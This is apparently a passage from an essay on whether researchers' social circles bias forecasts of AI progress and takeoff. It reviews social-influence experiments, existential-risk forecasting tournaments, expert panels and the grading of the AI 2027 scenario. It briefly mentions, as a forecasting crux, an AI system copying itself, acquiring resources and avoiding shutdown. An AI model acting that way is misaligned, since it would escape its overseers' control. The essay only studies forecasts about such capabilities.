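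In the equal networks, the diversity of guesses fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's average fell by 10%. Becker and colleagues noticed that people who began far from the truth changed their guesses most. They think accurate people put more weight on their own opinion, which gradually pulled the others towards them. In the centralised networks, the group became more accurate if the central person's first guess lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and less accurate if it didn't.

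The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Both found that people converge, and in Zurich the group's error fell slightly. Becker ran simulations based on earlier data and concluded that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement reliably. But a 10% smaller error doesn't remove the other problem Lorenz and colleagues found, that a narrow range of opinions can look more trustworthy than it is.

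The effect of social influence also depends on how the first guesses are distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When most guesses are moderate and a few are enormous, a simple average does badly because the enormous ones dominate it, and giving one person extra influence tends to help. Equal influence works better when the guesses are spread more evenly.

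Forecasts of AI often have the first, lopsided shape, since a date can't be much earlier than today but can be centuries away. This doesn't necessarily favour a community with a few dominant voices. In the model that Almaatouq and colleagues use, everyone has the same chance of being the central person, so that person will rarely hold an extreme opinion, whereas writers on AI often become prominent because their opinions are striking. A forecaster can also limit the effect of a few enormous guesses by taking the median, without giving anyone extra influence.

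The participants in these experiments had no careers or friendships at stake, and the experimenters knew the correct answer to each question. Takeoff forecasters may wait years for an answer, so the accurate ones have less reason to be confident and the rest have less reason to revise their forecasts.

Researchers often argue about categories, such as hard or slow takeoff, rather than numbers. People who exchange numbers can meet in the middle. According to Becker's review of the theory, a group choosing between two options will probably adopt the majority's initial view, so a mistaken majority may grow. He found no experiments that tested this in the simple setting he studied, but the theory is a reason to ask forecasters for dates and probabilities instead of asking whether takeoff will be hard or slow.

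### Whether researchers should share less

Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to study how results spread through a research community. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a model from two economists in which scientists compare an old method with a new one. Each scientist repeatedly tests whichever method looks better and tells some colleagues the result. If early bad luck makes the better method look worse to everyone, they all stop testing it and never discover the mistake. If results are shared less widely, a few scientists don't hear about the bad ones and keep testing the method long enough to show that it is better.

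Suppose ten scientists are choosing between an old method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. In simulations, the group settles on the better method about 89% of the time if everyone shares results with everyone, and about 97% if each scientist shares them with only two others. With less sharing, however, the group takes longer to reach an answer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit wasn't robust to changes in the model's parameters. If the new method is clearly better, a few trials will usually show it, so withholding results mainly wastes time. Zollman (2025) now concludes that there is no simple relationship between the shape of a network and what its members come to believe.

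The model is a better description of how researchers choose what to work on than of how they forecast takeoff. If every laboratory gave up on alternatives to language models after some discouraging early results, nobody would find out whether LeCun's design could work, so his refusal to follow the majority is useful even if he is probably wrong. A forecaster who expects slow progress, by contrast, will still see the next METR report, because new evidence arrives whatever forecasters believe.

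### Deference to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022) wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that the essay had a big effect on effective altruists although it contained no substantial new arguments. Garfinkel took this as evidence that many of them were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held these beliefs.

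Garfinkel thinks it is reasonable for people new to a subject to defer to experts, and Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else. But Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, for instance, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that this record at least offset Yudkowsky's experience, so his estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

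He also applied this to takeoff. In his view, nobody in the early or mid-2000s could justify great confidence in a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. When others later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. So members of this circle could move away from Yudkowsky's view when given reasons. But Christiano, who wrote the best-known of the later arguments, was also widely respected there, and some readers may have begun to defer to him instead.

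After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had chosen the first examples that came to mind and that they were "extremely plausibly a biased sample". He also admitted that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who break new ground nearly always have mixed records, and that most people without embarrassing predictions have never made a bold one. He found the effective altruist community's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade more compelling than any of Garfinkel's examples. But the shift is good evidence only to the extent that people made it for independent reasons. If they deferred to Yudkowsky, citing their agreement counts his opinion twice.

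Garfinkel answered that a person can be exceptionally good at finding important ideas without being good at putting probabilities on them. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, since someone could take the argument for a hard takeoff seriously because of Yudkowsky but estimate its probability from other evidence.

Ngo also pointed out that people sometimes publish their own impression and sometimes an opinion they have already adjusted towards other people's. Mixing the two can give one person's opinion a lot of weight. Suppose a leader thinks a hard takeoff is 90% likely, and nine followers privately put it at 10%. The average private opinion is 18%. If each follower instead publishes the midpoint between their own figure and the leader's, which is 50%, the average published forecast is 54%. To avoid this, forecasters could publish both their own impression and their adjusted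 view.

The whole debate relied on anecdotes. Nobody cited polls of the community taken before and after "Death with Dignity", which would have shown how far opinions moved and for how long.

### The San Francisco consensus

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, described a much larger circle in *The San Francisco Consensus*, the people leading AI development. He wrote that they argue in public about risks, regulation and open models, but that most of them expect bigger models to keep driving rapid progress, think the AI revolution will come much sooner than people used to expect, and are sure it will bring unprecedented benefits. He added that many of the experts expected superintelligence within two to five years.

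Schmidt has joked that everyone who believes this lives in San Francisco and that it may be something in the water. His own forecasts have varied. A blog summary of his views, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025), gives an average timeline of three years and Schmidt's own, more conservative timeline of six. Five months later, he told a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn from itself within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025).

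Schmidt knows many of the people he describes, but his account is only his impression of them. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show why they agree. People in San Francisco are more likely to have seen unreleased models, to have moved there because they already believed in AI, and to own shares in an AI company. Comparing these people with colleagues who do the same job for the same company in London would begin to separate these causes. If the Londoners forecast the same dates, the explanation would have to lie in the company, the work, or the kind of person who takes such a job.

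### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

There are better data on who works with whom. Researchers in AI safety mostly study how to keep powerful systems under control, and many worry about human extinction. Those in AI ethics mostly study present harms such as discrimination, and some consider talk of extinction a distraction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classified papers as safety or ethics by keyword, classified authors by their papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

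Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. This overstates the separation, because the categories are based on people's papers, and co-authors share papers. Two people who have written only with each other always end up in the same category, whatever their other interests. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose categories they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity and so can't correct for it. They also classified 51% of the authors as mixed, meaning their papers contained keywords from both fields.

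Their evidence that a few people connect the two fields is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but they still lay on 53% when the categories were shuffled, so most of that concentration is a general feature of the network. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against an expected 21.5%, which is a somewhat clearer sign of separation.

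People can also influence each other without writing papers together. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists four kinds of relationship between the fields that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified: open confrontation, mutual neglect, peaceful separation and critical cooperation. A safety researcher who argues with critics every week could have the same co-authors as one who never reads them.

Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data make it plausible that safety researchers seldom work with people who would question their basic assumptions. But Roytburg and Miller didn't ask anyone for a forecast, so the data don't directly measure views on takeoff. To find out whether researchers' choice of co-authors affects their forecasts, one would have to compare the predictions of safety researchers who have many co-authors in other fields with those of safety researchers who have none.

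### Scepticism as an academic habit

Members of a social circle can also share a habit of doubt. Academic culture may discourage talk of an intelligence explosion, but the evidence for this is anecdotal and comes mainly from a few remarks in Field and colleagues' interviews. Researchers who believe in an intelligence explosion could stay quiet because they fear ridicule or because the standard of proof is high.

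Suppose professors publicly support a dramatic claim only when they are at least 95% sure of it, but publicly dismiss it whenever they think it unlikely. If ninety professors think an intelligence explosion is 60% likely and ten think it is 5% likely, only the ten will speak. A journalist will hear ten sceptics and no believers, although the professors' average estimate is 54.5%. The high standard of proof protects universities from hype, but it also delays changes in their public position if the evidence accumulates gradually.

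A survey could test for both effects by asking academics for a probability and telling a random half of them that their names would be published. Running the same experiment inside an AI company would show whether its employees feel pressure in the opposite direction.

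## Tests of whether shared views bias forecasts

Comparing signed forecasts with anonymous ones would show whether colleagues affect what researchers say, but testing whether colleagues make each other less accurate requires comparing their forecasts with events. The forecasts need to be dated, come from people in identifiable groups, and concern questions that now have answers. Very little of what researchers have written about takeoff qualifies. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting as a whole.

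A social group's wrong forecast doesn't by itself show that the group is biased, because everyone else may have made the same mistake. Suppose one group expects a model to score 40% on a test, another expects 20%, and the model scores 60%. The average forecast was 30 points too low, and each group differed from that average by only 10 points. When every group errs by a similar amount in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be the question, the data or a shared forecasting method than any one group.

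Forecasts of how fast AI will progress and forecasts of its consequences need separate tests, because a social circle could predict next year's benchmark scores almost exactly and still be badly wrong about how many jobs the models will replace.

### Arguments between groups

If two groups disagree because they have seen different evidence, exchanging it should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The tournament's four-stage process encouraged them to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

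The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

The tournament's format may partly explain this. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled exchanging written notes with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also came disproportionately from the effective altruism community. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed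 in social circle as well as expertise.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks. Part of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general, and evidence about AI would not resolve that part.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary of the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the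 other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events contributed to even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

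Percentage points understate how much the sceptics changed their minds. An argument that triples a person's estimated odds of a catastrophe moves someone who starts at 25% to 50%, but someone who starts at 0.1% only to 0.3%. Measured in odds, the two groups moved by roughly similar proportions: the concerned group's estimate fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. But the concerned group's odds, about 330 times the sceptics' at the beginning, were still about 210 times theirs at the end.

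Participants also looked for cruxes, in this case events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. An invented example shows how a crux can narrow a disagreement. A concerned person thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, so their current estimate is 20%. A sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 1% if it happened and 0.02% if it didn't, so their current estimate is about 0.12%. The gap between them is about 20 percentage points, and would widen to 29 if the event happened or shrink to 10 if it didn't. If the event's true probability is 30%, midway between their estimates, the expected gap is about 16 points.

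The best crux they found was much weaker than that, and would narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The wording was itself open to dispute, because "avoid being shut down" could mean renting servers from several cloud companies or, much harder, breaking into secure computing clusters.

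The institute concluded that most of the disagreement was about things people wouldn't be able to observe by 2030. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, fairly close to the concerned group's 40%. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of intelligent species driving others to extinction and was more willing to trust long theoretical arguments.

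These starting assumptions are close to the takeoff dispute itself. The groups' refusal to move doesn't show which of them was biased, but the result makes it hard to believe that they disagreed mainly because they had heard different arguments. One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence, though it acknowledges that people may also conform. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants, which makes this finding harder to interpret.

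Events may do more than arguments to bring different groups' forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months without an organised debate. The participants may have been responding to the same new models, or to one another.

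### How the tournament's questions turned out

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. On three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, exam questions and the understanding of long texts, models achieved scores to which experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

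Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a rough measure of how well its view predicted all four results. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the questions were independent. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one question.

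Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts were also further off about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, but it stayed at $7.50.

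In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. AI experts may have had better information about AI. But the results also fit a general tendency for specialists to be optimistic about their own field, in which case whether they look insightful or biased depends on whether the field speeds up. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extension of the existing trend.

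Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The AI experts' better short-term forecasts therefore don't show that they were right to fear extinction more.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet was also about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Both thought it unlikely, but AI did reach that standard, and Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability Christiano had. A reader who had found their views equally credible beforehand should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by about 2 to 1.

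That is modest evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics more than the shape of a takeoff. DeepMind's systems had missed a gold medal by one point a year earlier, so AI's final step to gold was small. One could credit Yudkowsky with expecting faster progress and still think Christiano was right to expect gradual progress.

### The expert panel's record

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that the vast majority of experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But disagreement between the experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

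In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was probably substantially underestimating progress.

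That conclusion is reasonable, but one benchmark score is weak support for it. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five of 15 right about 5% of the time. Earlier models had also solved three of the 15 between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

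A second forecast showed the same pattern. In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. If 2026 ends with a much longer horizon, group membership will explain little of the error, because the three groups' forecasts were so similar.

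Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that what the leaders said would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

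Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so the conclusion suits him, but he also lists his own mistakes. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast that the leading companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

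One of Todd's explanations could apply to people in any circle. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, because each adds two points. But low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is more like one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who add points when they should multiply will predict too little progress while scores are low.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

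At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community.

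If that community exaggerated the speed of AI, its forecasts should have been too high, but they were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88% against a result of 80.9%), and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

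Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse, and wrong in both directions. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

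In one survey, people who expected transformative machines by 2030 forecast no better or worse than those who expected them later. This is some of the best available evidence on whether shared views bias forecasts, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. But nearly everyone surveyed expected such machines by 2040, so the survey compares two parts of one community. The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, which wrote the analysis with AI Digest, also belong to that community.

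*AI 2027* offers a harder test because its forecasters committed to a detailed scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace the scenario predicted. For example, if the scenario had a score reaching 50% after six months and real models took a year, the pace was one half. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

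The individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. Its annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The revenue gap had grown by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion, against $38 billion for the scenario's largest company.

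The overall grade depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged them by category. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025, but they considered this method a worse guide. They graded their own work, but they published the whole list in a spreadsheet, so others can check the grades. Todd also points out that the scenario described the course its writers considered most likely, while their median dates were later. Treating the scenario as their central forecast makes them look more mistaken than they were.

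The grade also affects their forecast of takeoff. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about mid-2027 and late 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these estimates assume that the transition will happen at the same fraction of the predicted speed, so they don't test the scenario's central claim about what happens after AI takes over coding.

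Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right in an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote in 2021. Two of the exceptions were events that happened sooner than he expected: American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. He was therefore right or even too cautious about the speed of AI progress, but wrong about one of its consequences. The blog's writer is not a neutral judge, because he helped with *AI 2027*.

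Some public figures predicted much faster progress than occurred. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate does not represent AI forecasters in general.

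### People close to the research

METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work in the part of Berkeley where belief in rapid AI progress is common. If their surroundings had made them exaggerate, their forecasts of acceleration should have been too high. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In METR's central estimates, AI contributed a factor of about 1.7.

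This question has not really been resolved, because METR's figure is an estimate. At the low end of its range, AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.2, which would make Greenblatt right. Still, if these forecasters were wrong, they underestimated the acceleration.

The table lists the main forecasts. Events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six, so a low probability for an event that later happened isn't necessarily a mistake. For such forecasts, the last column shows only which way they leaned.

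| Group | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | Achieved | Too slow |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | Achieved | Too slow |
| Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Under 8% | Achieved | Too slow |
| Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Over 16% | Achieved | Too slow, by less |
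| Climate experts, 2022 tournament | Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Too fast |
| LEAP experts | Best score on hard coding problems, 2026 | 14% | 33% around the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| LEAP experts | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
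| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* forecasters | Overall pace of measured progress | 100% | About 65% in 2025, later revised to 75% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* forecasters | Largest AI company's revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
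| Greenblatt | AI's effect on research speed, 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times, on METR's central figures | Probably too slow |

Forecasts of AI progress were more often too slow than too fast, and most claims that AI had hit a wall erred in the same direction. *AI 2027* is the main exception, though even its forecasters underestimated revenue. The AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts were not consistently too high, as they would have been if belonging to the AI safety community produced a strong bias towards expecting fast progress. Superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 are better evidence of a shared error. The superforecasters may have relied too much on the assumption that the world changes slowly, which usually works well for forecasting politics.

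### Predictions within a lifetime

People have also suspected AI experts of a more personal bias, predicting that human-level AI will arrive just early enough for them to live to see it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. If the law held, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would tend to predict human-level AI in a little under 50 years, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation would tend to predict it in a little under 20.

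In "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive around the time they can expect to die. From a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy. The dates didn't cluster around the end of the predictors' expected lifetimes, so the idea seemed to be false.

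Armstrong and Sotala noticed that more than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction itself. Predictors may have chosen this range because it is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that nobody will hold them to it. They could also have had good reasons for their dates, and many of those dates were still in the future when the paper appeared.

Another of the paper's findings came from a mistake. The paper reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions, which seemed to show that expertise was of little use. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how people had arrived at their predictions, and they accepted the correction.

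AI Impacts then revised the data and sorted the predictors by background. Researchers working on AGI tended to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The revision makes social circles look more important than the original paper did, but it doesn't show which group was biased. The data also consist of statements that people chose to make in public, so they leave out researchers who had no date in mind or thought it foolish to name one.

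### What the resolved questions leave out

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look too cautious. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for the end of 2026, and five will prove too low and five too high. By the end of May, AI may have passed two of the low ones. The high ones can't be counted as mistakes yet, because AI still has seven months to reach them. An early scorecard would therefore show two underestimates and no overestimates, although the panel's errors were balanced. This bias affects the LEAP forecasts and several of Todd's examples, but not the AI Digest survey, whose deadline had passed.

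Most of the resolved AI questions also come from a single period of fast progress. A group that always predicts rapid change will look skilled then, whether or not it understands why progress is fast. The climate results show that similar optimism can be wrong in other fields. Distinguishing understanding from habitual optimism would require forecasts from the same group in both a fast period and a slow one.

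Forecasters prefer questions that are easy to settle, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Even RE-Bench, which is meant to measure AI research ability, uses well-defined problems with quick feedback. A group might predict every score correctly and still misjudge how soon AI will be able to run a research programme.

Almost none of the resolved questions are about takeoff, that is, how much AI progress will accelerate once AI does most of the research. The questions cover how good AI will be on a certain date, so two forecasters could agree on every benchmark until 2028 and still disagree completely about progress in 2029.

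Some relevant forecasts can be checked soon. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave its own version of that prediction about a 6% chance. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Even a clear yes would settle only the timing of AGI's arrival. To test views about takeoff, forecasters would also have to state in advance how much they expect AI to improve in the year after AGI arrives.
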